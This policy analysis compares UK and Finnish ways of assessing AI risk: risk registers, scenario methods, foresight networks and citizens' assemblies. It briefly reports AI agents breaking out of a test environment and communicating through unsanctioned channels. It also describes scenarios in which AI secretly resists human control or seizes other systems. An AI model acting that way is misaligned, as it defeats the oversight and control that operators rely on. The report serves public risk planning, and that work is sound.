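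Events over the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for an entry. In September, Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026) about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute in which AI agents took actions their operators had not intended. One agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents communicated over several days through channels they were not meant to have. All the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan thought existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

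The government is now preparing for AI incidents as emergencies. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and more widely than those the government was set up to handle. The government also promised to explore stronger protection for hospitals, utilities and other essential services against loss of control, through a cybersecurity bill and the wider rules. In the register, a sudden event that needs an emergency response is an acute risk, so the government's plans no longer fit its classification of AI as only a chronic risk.

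### Where the panels' forecasts would fall

The register has no score for an AI catastrophe, but its bands show how much the choice of panel would matter. Weighting LEAP's scenario forecasts as before puts the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at about 0.3% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, or 0.7% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. Both figures fall in the second band.

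The MIT panel's mean estimate of 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities falls in the fourth band, along with the pandemic. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian article in The Strategist, also uses the UK assessment as a benchmark for AI risk. It puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10% to 20%, which would be in the same band.

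None of these figures could go straight into the register:

- **Definition.** The register's top impact score requires much less harm than either panel's definition of a catastrophe, since a failure of the water supply can reach it.
- **Geography.** Both panels considered harm anywhere in the world, while the register mainly counts harm in the UK. A catastrophe in Asia could satisfy either panel's definition and have a modest direct impact on Britain.
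- **Scenario.** The panels estimated the chance of any event that met their definition. A department would score one particular scenario, which should be less likely than the whole category.
- **Period.** If the government treated the risk as malicious, it would use two years. At a constant rate, LEAP's 0.3% would shrink to about 0.13% and drop into the first band, while MIT's 21.5% would become about 9% and stay in the fourth.

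To add an AI catastrophe to the register, a department would therefore have to write its own scenario and ask experts about it. If it used a published estimate instead, the choice between two respected expert panels could move the risk by two bands before anyone had discussed the effects in Britain.

The score would also not show how much risk is acceptable. The matrix ranks risks for planners but has no threshold above which a risk is intolerable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of risk thresholds and definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

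### Changes since Covid-19

The Covid-19 Inquiry and the House of Lords have criticised the national assessment for relying on single scenarios, for groupthink and for making too little use of outsiders. As an example of the first problem, the health department based its pandemic scenario before Covid-19 on influenza. Planners who prepare for one disease may lack what they need for another that spreads differently. The government now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread.

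Broader reform of the scenarios is slower. In its July 2025 reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) promised to review how the assessment could give more prominence to variations on each risk. A year later, the review was still under way, and the Cabinet Office expected to apply its lessons from 2027. The government is also working on a trial of another approach with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method earlier. The new approach would consider how well the country could respond to a wider range of scenarios. This could suit AI better than a single worst case, because people disagree about how a loss of control would unfold.

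The government created an Expert Advisory Programme to bring in more outsiders. By July 2025 it had set up five groups and planned three more. The groups cover subjects including behavioural science, security and essential services. A separate panel looks at people who are especially vulnerable in emergencies. Officials have also built a tool that estimates how many people an emergency would affect disproportionately.

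To counter groupthink, the Inquiry recommended red teams, groups whose job is to attack the prevailing assumptions. The government first used one in its 2026 review of response capabilities. That exercise tested whether the country was ready for the scenarios, not whether officials had chosen the right ones. The government has also promised independent panels to examine plans and preparations for the largest emergencies, and ran a pilot in December 2025. Challenging the scenarios and scores themselves is still mainly the job of the expert advisory groups, which review the risk owners' drafts.

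## The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030

Each department scores a single worst case for the risk register. The Government Office for Science, which helped to write the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, instead describes five scenarios for AI in 2030 and doesn't give any of them a probability.

The Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios hurriedly in 2023, for the November summit at Bletchley Park. Short versions appeared in October 2023 in its *Future risks of frontier AI*. The full account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025. By then, parts of it were becoming outdated. In one scenario, investors abandon AI in 2025 and cause a brief financial crisis. According to the second edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), external funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025.

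### How five uncertainties became five scenarios

The 2023 team first looked for critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are very hard to predict. It identified 27 candidates through desk research and expert workshops, from chip supply to the level of global conflict, and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

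Next, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor. At the low end of capability, AI only responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, it acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself. The office admits that this split is unrealistically simple, but it keeps the number of combinations manageable. Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, while five outcomes each would give 3,125.

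In the third stage, the team narrowed down the 32 combinations using a technique called morphological analysis. They looked for pairs of outcomes that could not plausibly occur together, rather than judging each combination as a whole. The five factors form ten pairs, each with four possible pairs of outcomes, so there were 40 pairs of outcomes to check. Rejecting one pair of outcomes eliminates the eight combinations that contain it, because each of the other three factors can still take either of its two values.

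In the 2026 edition, for example, the lowest level of AI adoption conflicts with the highest level of labour displacement. Organisations at that level of adoption use AI mainly for certain tasks and don't let it do much on its own, and a company that keeps people in charge of most tasks cannot also have replaced large numbers of them with AI. The office allows that uneven adoption could still eliminate many jobs in a few sectors, so the combination is implausible only at the extremes.

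These checks left 13 combinations in 2023. Experts then voted, and the team picked five that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful, rather than the five most likely. One of them, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", combines very capable AI with open access, although the experts thought high capability fitted best with a few large companies controlling access.

Finally, the team wrote a narrative for each scenario and put back the detail that the two-way split had removed. Each finished scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each factor.

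### Who took part

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the 2023 work through workshops and peer review. The October 2023 paper gives the number from industry and universities as over 30. The Government Office for Science names 29 outside experts, six of whom worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The office warned in its October paper that competition for investment was highly likely to influence what people in the industry said about AI, in public and in private.

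The 2026 project team came from the Government Office for Science, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Thirteen government bodies took part in the scenario workshops, including the Treasury and the ministries of defence, health and justice. The office also names 16 outside experts who reviewed drafts or gave advice. Four of them had also contributed in 2023, and only one, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, worked at a leading developer of frontier AI. The office doesn't say how many people took part in total or how many workshops it held.

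The exercise was therefore expert-led, like the forecasting panels, but with much more input from officials who might use the result. Members of the public had no part in choosing the scenarios, but 32 discussed the finished set in 2023.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 team kept the five uncertainties, with some changes to their names and contents, and added labour displacement as a sixth. It had been part of the factor for how much people use AI, but reviewers thought this mixed up two different things. Separating them helps distinguish scenarios such as "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". AI is equally capable and adoption is high in both, but most workers keep their jobs in the first, while AI pushes unemployment to recession levels in the second.

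The team also rewrote the evidence and all the narratives. It does not mention a new round of elimination and voting in its account of the update, and four of the five scenarios follow on from earlier ones. For instance, "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint altogether.

The table gives the 2026 scores. A higher security score means AI is safer, and a higher displacement score means it replaces more workers.

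| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Both editions use a five-point scale, but the same score can mean different things in each. In the 2026 edition, even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the systems available in June 2026. That edition also dropped the low extreme from 2023, AI that only responds to requests, because AI agents could already carry out long tasks with little supervision.

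"Augmented Growth" is the new, more favourable scenario. The 2023 team left out any largely benign future because most of the experts it consulted thought reaching one would require government action. In "Augmented Growth", AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, the economy booms, and unemployment stays stable. Both the 2023 and the new scenarios are supposed to exclude new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. But in "Augmented Growth" the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, have agreed on shared safety standards, which seems to require action by the UK government. A team that wanted to test such an agreement would find it already in place.

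To make room, the office merged two of the 2023 scenarios into "Take-Off". Both had the highest capability score, but in one, AI was unsafe, open to everyone and not widely used, while in the other, it was fairly safe, controlled by a big company and used everywhere. "Take-Off" is now the only scenario with the most capable AI, and that AI secretly resists human control. A department that wants to plan for extremely capable AI that stays under control, or that few people adopt, has to write its own scenario.

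### Testing a policy

The office recommends stress testing, in which officials consider a proposed policy under each scenario and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change now. For example, a department might plan to retrain office workers displaced by AI for other office jobs. In "Slow Burn", few people would need the scheme. In "Augmented Growth", it could work well, because companies are hiring people to integrate and oversee AI.

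In "Transformation Economy", the scheme would probably fail. Only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work, mostly in jobs that depend on manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Income tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises, so the scheme would run short of money just when demand was highest. In "Take-Off", the economy grows fast, which might solve the funding problem, but most people can no longer contribute much through office work. The department could add courses in care work and the building trades, and decide in advance how to pay for a sudden rise in demand.

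This kind of test can expose an assumption, in this case that there will be other office jobs to move to. It can also help identify what to monitor, such as whether companies are still hiring junior staff. But the department cannot use it to work out how many places to fund, because that depends on how likely mass unemployment is.

Officials can also work backwards from a future they want, which the office calls backcasting, or ask how a sudden shock would affect their plans.

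The Department of Health and Social Care used the scenarios in its own study of AI. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It extended these further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others. These changes made the exercise more relevant to the department, but they left out "Open Frontier", in which widely available models help criminals and hostile states attack critical infrastructure, a scenario a health service might well want to test its plans against.

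### What the scenarios leave out

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios cover social effects in little depth. None of the six uncertainties is mainly about society, so loneliness, inequality and education come up only in the sections on adoption and jobs. The office suggests that policy teams develop these subjects themselves. It also says the scenarios focus on how many jobs AI displaces, and that teams may need to think more about job quality and how long people stay in a job.

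Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if a loss of trust led governments to intervene. The scenarios exclude UK government action, so they can cover such intervention only to a limited extent. Shortages of computing power, data and energy might also hold AI back in many futures, including ones where the office assumes rapid adoption.

The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, although it accepts that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this. One scenario in the 2023 set departed from this assumption, scoring 5 for capability and 2 for use. The office merged it with another scenario to form "Take-Off", which scores 4 for adoption.

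### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science considers the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work. It argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the full range of possible outcomes, let alone their chances, and that more data or calculation cannot resolve this uncertainty. In its October 2023 paper, the office also called quantitative forecasting a limited tool that often over- or underestimates technological progress. Forecasts can draw on too narrow a pool of experts, and they may miss things such as public acceptance, regulation or what happens when people combine several AI systems. The office added that forecasts are stronger when used alongside qualitative work.

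The scenarios' design is another reason to leave out probabilities. The scenarios overlap, and the real future may contain parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. They also assume that the UK government does nothing new before 2030, which the office considers implausible. LEAP's organisers had a similar difficulty with their three scenarios, and ended up asking panellists to predict which scenario other panellists would choose.

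But a forecaster can reply that a decision implies a probability. Suppose the retraining scheme costs £100 million now and will save £1 billion if mass unemployment comes, but nothing otherwise. It is worth the money only if the chance of mass unemployment is above 10% (£100 million ÷ £1 billion). A department that rejects the scheme on cost grounds is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if no one has estimated it.

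Even a rough forecast could help, though a defender of scenarios could fairly object to precise ones because the saving is also a guess. If the saving could be anywhere from £500 million to £5 billion, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 20% to 2%. A forecast of 6% would not settle the matter, but a 30% chance would justify the scheme across the whole range, and a 1% chance would rule it out.

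Policymakers don't need probabilities, though, when one policy does better than another in every possible future. The 2023 report identified three "low regret" areas of this kind: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international cooperation. But money spent on skills can't be spent on anything else, and the five scenarios are only a sample of what could happen. Most hard choices are between policies that do well in different futures.

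When scenarios have no stated probabilities, officials can also assign them without noticing. An official who prefers actions that help in most of the scenarios is in effect treating all five as equally likely. Progress slows in two of them and accelerates sharply in one, which implies a 40% chance of a slowdown and a 20% chance of a sharp acceleration, although nobody has judged either to be that likely. The health department effectively gave a slowdown no weight.

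The office also makes judgements about likelihood, since it had to decide which combinations were too implausible to keep. In 2023 it listed "wildcards" that it considered possible but not likely by 2030, including AI that repeatedly improves itself until it surpasses everyone at everything. In the 2026 scenario "Take-Off", rapid self-improvement is part of the main story, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office seems to have decided that such a future had become more plausible, but readers cannot tell by how much. The change also weakens the claim that data cannot resolve deep uncertainty, since three years of evidence moved both ends of the range.

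The forecasters have the better argument for spending decisions, but they would need questions more specific than a whole scenario. A department could use "Transformation Economy" to work out how its scheme might fail, then ask a panel for the chance that UK unemployment will exceed 8% in 2030 under current policy and under the proposed policy. The panel could answer without deciding which of the five scenarios had occurred.

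## Finland's foresight network

In the UK, a central team wrote the scenarios for AI in 2030, and other departments took part through workshops. Finland spreads its foresight work across all twelve ministries, and parliament has to respond to the result. Finnish governments have given parliament a Report on the Future every term since 1993. The government (Statsrådet in Swedish) published the latest, *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1*, on 18 September 2025. It looks ahead to 2045 and covers topics from Russia to migration, so AI is only a small part of it.

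### How the parts connect

The ministries monitor a shared list of 26 trends. One or more ministries lead on each trend and keep its description and indicators up to date, so they don't have to start the next report from scratch. The report has two parts. Officials from all the ministries write the first, which contains the scenarios, and the government chooses a theme for the second.

Agencies, regional councils, researchers and companies form a looser national network around the ministries. Its members supply experts for the report and can reuse the results. In February 2026, for example, the council for the region around Helsinki presented the government's four scenarios in its own planning slides (Uudenmaan liitto, 2026). Agencies also produce their own scenarios. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, held four workshops and four expert interviews for its *Kyberturvallisuuden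 skenaariot 2035* (2026), a set of cybersecurity scenarios in which AI is one of the factors. The Erätauko foundation runs dialogues with citizens alongside the official work.

The finished report goes to parliament's Committee for the Future. The committee hears experts, collects opinions from other committees and drafts a response, which the full parliament adopts. The government then has to decide what to do about each demand in the response and report on its progress every year, until the committee agrees the demand is no longer relevant.

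### The cycle from 2023 to 2026

| When | What happened | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Work began | Officials from 12 ministries |
| March and April 2024 | 14 workshops on the main uncertainties | 283 participants |
| 30 May 2024 | National forum, FinnSight | 436 participants |
| Autumn 2024 | Ministries worked out what each scenario would mean for them | 12 ministries |
| 2023 to 2025 | 40 citizens' dialogues | About 300 people |
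| 18 September 2025 | Government published part 1 | |
| Autumn 2025 to spring 2026 | Hearings in the Committee for the Future | 58 experts, plus written statements |
| 22 April 2026 | Committee adopted its report | 16 members of parliament |
| 27 May 2026 | Parliament sent the government eight demands | |

The officials first identified the 26 trends from 12 existing foresight reports and an expert survey that drew 133 replies. They then selected 14 factors, including the EU, the global economy and technology, that were very uncertain, mattered a great deal to Finland and strongly affected one another. A second survey on these 14 drew 212 replies.

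Each workshop lasted three hours and sketched four possible paths to 2045 for one factor. Four paths for each of 14 factors give about 268 million possible combinations. The officials reduced them as the British team had, by ruling out pairs of incompatible paths. The 14 factors form 91 pairs, each with 16 combinations of paths, so a complete check requires 1,456 judgements, compared with 40 in the UK's first exercise. The officials ended up with four scenarios: a world of cooperation, a world of tech giants, a world of rival blocs and a collapsing world.

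The ministries jointly identified suitable experts and researchers, but they set no entry requirement like the MIT study's two years of relevant work. The government reports how many people replied or attended but not how many it invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. Adding up the attendance figures could count some people twice, because the same person could attend a workshop and the forum. Citizens came to the dialogues through partner organisations, including schools, towns and associations for pensioners, Roma people, reservists and people with brain injuries. On average, seven or eight people attended each dialogue.

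In its response to the previous report, parliament had asked for officials to write the first part without political steering. The steering group nevertheless consisted of five state secretaries, who in Finland are ministers' political appointees. Although their task was to make sure the work followed parliament's instructions rather than to edit the scenarios, the work was not completely separate from politics.

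No government programme has yet drawn on this cycle's scenarios, because Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's coalition agreed its programme in June 2023, two months before the work began. The first that could do so will follow the election of April 2027. In the meantime, the government lists other uses for the scenarios, such as ministries' strategies, risk management and drafting laws.

Parliament (Eduskunta) wants to change this order. In its letter to the government, *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026), its first demand is that the scenarios be finished about a year before each election, so that parties can use them in manifestos and coalition talks. During those talks, the coalition would choose the theme of the other part, which it would publish early in the term, while there is still time to act on it.

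### What the process has found about AI

Finland's foresight work treats AI mainly as an economic and social trend. Among its 26 trends, AI comes under "disruptive technologies", and it is not one of the 14 uncertainties. The technology workshop, held on 9 April 2024, was the largest of the 14 workshops, with 36 participants, and covered AI alongside quantum computing, 6G networks, robots and space. It produced four paths, each of which describes AI in a sentence or two.

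| Path for technology | AI in 2045 |
|---|---|
| Optimism | Highly intelligent and good at making decisions |
| Dynasties | Tech giants own the advanced systems, and humanoid robots do most physical paid work |
| Struggle | The US and China have advanced AI, but scarce resources slow its spread |
| Decline | AI reached human level, then became mediocre as it relied more and more on AI-generated data |

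Only one of the Finnish paths mentions human-level AI, and in that path the AI gets worse again. In the UK's "Take-Off" scenario, by contrast, AI surpasses human level by 2030.

Loss of control does appear in the report as one of its "wild cards", which are surprising events that readers can use to disturb a scenario. In this wild card, a new cluster of supercomputers produces the first superintelligent machine. The machine tries to take control of every other promising AI system as a potential rival, all the world's digital infrastructure is in danger, and protective measures come too late. The description is only a few lines long and includes no probability. The German futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller wrote all the wild cards, and the others in the technology group include the discovery of alien machinery on the Moon. An official who reads them together has little reason to plan for a superintelligent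 machine.

The Committee for the Future (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta) went into more detail in the AI section of its report, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026). AI was one of seven themes the committee chose for its hearings in spring 2026. The committee asked how AI can influence what people think, what will follow from the spread of AI agents, and whether young people will still find work.

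One expert said that by 2035 public services and companies might depend on long chains of data, models, cloud services and coding agents. If a few suppliers dominated, a single faulty update could disrupt dozens or hundreds of processes in different sectors at once. The same expert expected some systems that improve their own code to provide services and others to attack them. The committee also heard that employment among early-career workers had fallen by 16% in the US occupations most exposed to AI. There was no comparable fall in Finland or Denmark, possibly because Finnish companies were slower to adopt AI.

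The committee concluded that technology would bring unprecedented productivity growth along with risks to social peace. It did not discuss AI-designed pathogens or AI systems that escape human control, the two dangers that take up much of the expert panels' attention. None of the 58 experts it heard worked for a company that develops frontier AI.

In the final step, Parliament left out even this detail. Its third demand is that the government improve its preparedness for the changes AI brings, and for uncertainty and continual crises in general. Parliament named no ministry, deadline or sum of money. By then, more than two years had passed since the technology workshop, and the committee had observed that AI capabilities change from month to month.

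### Do the claimed benefits hold up?

Supporters of foresight networks say the networks cover more ground, pick up early signals and give many bodies a stake in the result. The Finnish evidence is strongest for the shared stake, at least inside government. According to Statsrådet, the National Audit Office found that the new way of preparing the report had strengthened cooperation between ministries, spread common methods and taught the officials who took part. Experts who appeared before the committee largely agreed. These findings concern skills and working habits and don't show that any decision improved.

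The shared analysis also did not lead to an agreed plan. Experts told the committee that the report proposes measures without considering whether government, companies or charities should carry them out in each scenario. A ministry that helped write the report can therefore accept all of it without taking on any particular task.

Hundreds of people took part, but the process still left large gaps. Experts pointed out that the scenarios leave out most of Asia except China, all of Latin America, and Finland's Nordic and Baltic neighbours. They also found too little on ecological tipping points and on changes within Finland, such as its ageing population, although they accepted the focus on the outside world as a deliberate choice. Some suspected that the effort to agree on one shared picture had narrowed people's imagination. Officials tend to write about futures that the state can prepare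 for, and to treat anything that doesn't fit as a wild card.

The best evidence for early signals comes from the committee's own technology reviews, which are separate from the ministries' work. The first, in 2013, ranked open data and big data highest among 100 technologies. By 2018, four years before ChatGPT, neural networks and deep learning had moved to the top. That was a good call but not an especially early one, since deep learning was already attracting heavy investment. The latest edition, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), reviews another 100 technologies, which the researchers assessed with help from AI. According to the committee, they expect three of these to do the most to change how value is created over the next 20 years: global broadband, groups of cooperating AI agents, and trustworthy AI systems.

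Finland's foresight work is weakest in its link to decisions. The OECD found in an earlier review of Finland that foresight had little connection with decision-making, and the ministries have since told the committee much the same. Several said that foresight does not feed systematically into budgets, which still rely largely on past data. They also said that collecting information takes up time they need for analysis, and that foresight easily gives way to more urgent work when senior managers don't insist on it. This evidence is credible because the ministries were describing their own shortcomings.

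The UK's scenarios leave out probabilities on purpose, but experts in Finland told the committee that the lack of probabilities made it harder to set priorities. The committee agreed that the report would be more useful with a more systematic assessment of likelihoods. It had heard, for example, that Finland is warming faster than the world average but could become much colder if a major Atlantic current collapsed. Preparing for both would mean breeding crops for opposite climates, and a ministry that cannot fund everything needs some idea of which is more likely. Even so, parliament did not include probabilities in its eight demands.

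Experts valued the citizens' dialogues but could not tell how these had affected the scenarios or the conclusions. Parliament took up this complaint. Its second demand is that the government use dialogues to judge the report's findings from the point of view of everyday life, which would at least give participants a defined task.

### The contrast with Singapore

Singapore's foresight system is as established as Finland's but is organised differently. Its defence ministry took up scenario planning in the 1980s, and the practice then spread to the rest of the government. The Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the Prime Minister's Office, now leads the work. Civil servants learn scenario planning in training courses, whereas Finnish officials learn mainly by helping to write the report.

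In Singapore, the people who write scenarios are close to those who make decisions, and this link is the weakest part of Finland's system. A central unit can also revise a scenario about AI without waiting for twelve ministries to agree. But fewer outsiders see the work before it is final, and no parliamentary committee has to hear critics and publish what they said. Finland does have this requirement, and much of what is known about the faults of its report comes from it.

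## What lay participants add and how they are consulted

The experts who reviewed Finland's foresight report could not tell what difference the citizens' dialogues had made. Lay people's contribution is easier to see when they do the same task as experts. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that made this comparison and also gave the task to AI agents.

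### The Futures Wheel

A Futures Wheel is a diagram of the consequences of a change. Participants write the change in the middle and ask what would happen next. They ask the same question about each answer to find second-order consequences, then ask it again about those to find third-order ones.

One change in the experiment was the griefbot, an avatar that imitates a dead relative using old messages. A first-order consequence is that families start talking to the avatar every day. A second-order consequence is that relatives quarrel over its misuse and sue one another. A third-order consequence is that the courts become overloaded if enough families sue.

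The other three uses of AI were a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, and an app that would match people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. Companion chatbots are already in wide use, while the app is only a concept.

The researchers recruited 42 experts and 42 lay people through an online panel. Each worked alone. In each group, 24 people had no help and 18 could ask an AI system for suggestions. The agents all ran on the language model GPT-4.1 mini and represented six attitudes to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. They completed the exercise 30 times for each use of AI.

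Finally, 290 domain experts, including developers, designers and lawyers, rated the risks without knowing their source. Among other things, they judged whether each risk was systemic, meaning it could affect whole markets or society at large.

| Who filled in the wheel | Distinct risks per use of AI | Share judged systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 7 to 17 | 12% to 100% |
| Lay people alone | 14 to 20 | At most 43% |
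| Experts with AI help | 23 to 32 | 43% to 63% |
| Lay people with AI help | 13 to 23 | 43% or more |
| AI agents | 27 to 47 in an average run | 93% |

The experts named few risks, but the raters considered them more likely than the risks the agents named. AI suggestions lengthened the experts' lists much more than the lay people's.

Lay people also described risks in more emotional and personal terms. They wrote that people could die or lose their jobs, while the agents wrote about regulatory fragmentation and market volatility. This is the researchers' own reading of the lists, since the raters did not score risks for emotion.

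The agents' lead on systemic risks is less impressive than it looks. In the third round, the agents were told to give systemic consequences, and a language model may follow such an instruction more literally than a volunteer does. Different experts rated the agents' risks and the human ones, which may also explain some of the gap. In interviews, seven specialists judged only about 75% of the agents' risks systemic. One doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. The specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed, such as a child telling the toy about abuse without any adult ever finding out.

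These results apply only partly to frontier AI. All four products offer some kind of personal support, and Fröhling and colleagues point out that they studied risks from particular uses, not from the capabilities of the underlying model. The same toy could pose different risks with a more powerful model. Participants were not asked to consider AI-designed pathogens or loss of control. The study also grouped participants by expertise, not by exposure to the products, so it cannot show what grieving relatives or parents in particular would have added.

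### How likely, and how acceptable

The wheel produces a list of possible harms. Someone must then judge how likely each harm is and how much of that risk to accept, and different people may be best suited to each judgment.

Likelihood is a question of fact, so forecasters can be wrong about it, and scoring their forecasts sometimes shows who was. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public made much less accurate forecasts than experts and superforecasters. LEAP's public sample is therefore more useful for learning what people expect than for correcting the experts.

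Judgments about whether a risk is acceptable can't be scored against outcomes. Suppose everyone agrees that a new model adds a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster and will also speed up the search for new medicines. A patient waiting for a cure may want the developer to release the model, while a healthy parent may not. Neither is wrong about the facts, and a virologist's training does not determine whose preference should prevail.

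Judgments about what is harmful or acceptable are still connected to estimates of risk. People have to decide what counts as harm before anyone can estimate it, and a limit on risk is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it.

### Open calls, surveys and assemblies

In an open call for comment, a government publishes questions and anyone may reply. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared calls about AI in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. In the US, 74% came from individuals, many of them anonymous, while in Colombia 58% came from academics and only one respondent was classed as an individual.

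The background material did not help outsiders much. The US call on models whose weights anyone can download had 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond and did not attach the draft policy to its call. It published the final version six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. Australia did better. It allowed two months for replies, held a town hall and published a response that linked some of its plans to particular submissions. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group after many submissions had asked for specialist oversight.

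In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements about the points at which an AI system should require extra safeguards, and 166 took part. The researchers, who came from Oxford, the OECD and a research centre on AI governance, also ran a public consultation with open questions. Its 45 participants recommended 79 publications and other resources on the subject, so the consultation seems to have reached mostly people who already followed the debate.

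The experts rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They opposed letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and preferred panels of many stakeholders (1.08). They also wanted input from the people most affected (1.04) and, less strongly, from the general public (0.66). Academic institutions scored highest (1.43), though academics were also the largest group in the survey.

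The experts agreed that there should be a limit on acceptable risk (1.25), but they also agreed that reliable ways to estimate the risk are lacking (1.23). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding the limit should automatically block a release (0.00). If the public decided how much risk to accept, regulators would still need an estimate of the risk to compare with that limit.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly select members at random, brief them and ask them to agree on recommendations. DemocracyNext, which works on such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 of these and similar processes worldwide and concedes that they are slow, costly and hard to scale.

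Snohomish County, in Washington State, held a civic assembly in spring 2026 on how the county government should use AI. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the organisers posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. They chose members to match the county's population. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* listed a planned 40 members, but 29 took part. Each received $500 for about 40 hours of work.

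KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes how professors, heads of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway briefed the assembly's members, who also studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. The members acted out scenes, including one in which a caller reports a heart attack to an automated system that does not treat the call as urgent. No county employees spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members wished they could have questioned the people whose work they were writing rules for.

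A recommendation needed 80% of the votes to pass, and 35 did, including human control of final decisions and a board to oversee the county's AI systems. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees, but not to replace whole departments, failed with 79%, which is one vote short if all 29 members voted.

Members also disagreed about how much error to accept. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. For a system that makes 10,000 decisions a year, a 15% limit allows 1,500 mistakes and a 5% limit allows 500. An auditor's measurement of the error rate doesn't settle how many mistakes residents should have to accept.

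The county council had agreed beforehand to respond to the proposals. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, it was expected to say which ones it would adopt and why. The council received the report on 8 July 2026 and could reject any of it.

### The case for asking affected people

One argument for consulting affected people is that they know how harms occur in practice. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* that lay people can fill gaps in experts' knowledge by describing harms in the many settings where they live and work. For example, Australia's call for comment overlapped with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments. Someone who had received one of its demands could explain what contesting it was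 like, which the system's designers could not.

The argument from personal experience is weaker for the worst risks of frontier AI, because nobody has lived through an AI-aided epidemic. Consent is a better reason to ask the public about those risks. People cannot opt out of an epidemic the way a patient can refuse a risky operation, and most of those who would bear the risk would not profit from the model. A citizens' assembly cannot consent on everyone else's behalf, but it gives them more of a say than they would have if the developer decided alone. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and national governments.

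The third argument is that consultation builds trust, since people may accept a limit more readily if people like them helped to set it. But most of the evidence comes from those who took part, and a consultation that changes nothing could reduce trust. In a survey of OECD countries that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

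Organisers can make AI risk easier for lay participants to follow, although some of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed doubted that the public, including those most at risk, could contribute much to such a technical subject. Barnett and colleagues gave participants short stories about harms from AI in the news media and asked who should do what to prevent them. This produced 228 suggestions after the researchers merged duplicates and removed unsuitable answers. In Snohomish County, members asked one of the speakers whether they would ever find out that an algorithm had influenced a decision about a permit or a benefit. This is a good question, and asking it requires no knowledge of how the algorithm works. Lay people would still struggle to estimate the chance of a novel catastrophe, as experts do, but an assembly can leave that task to others.

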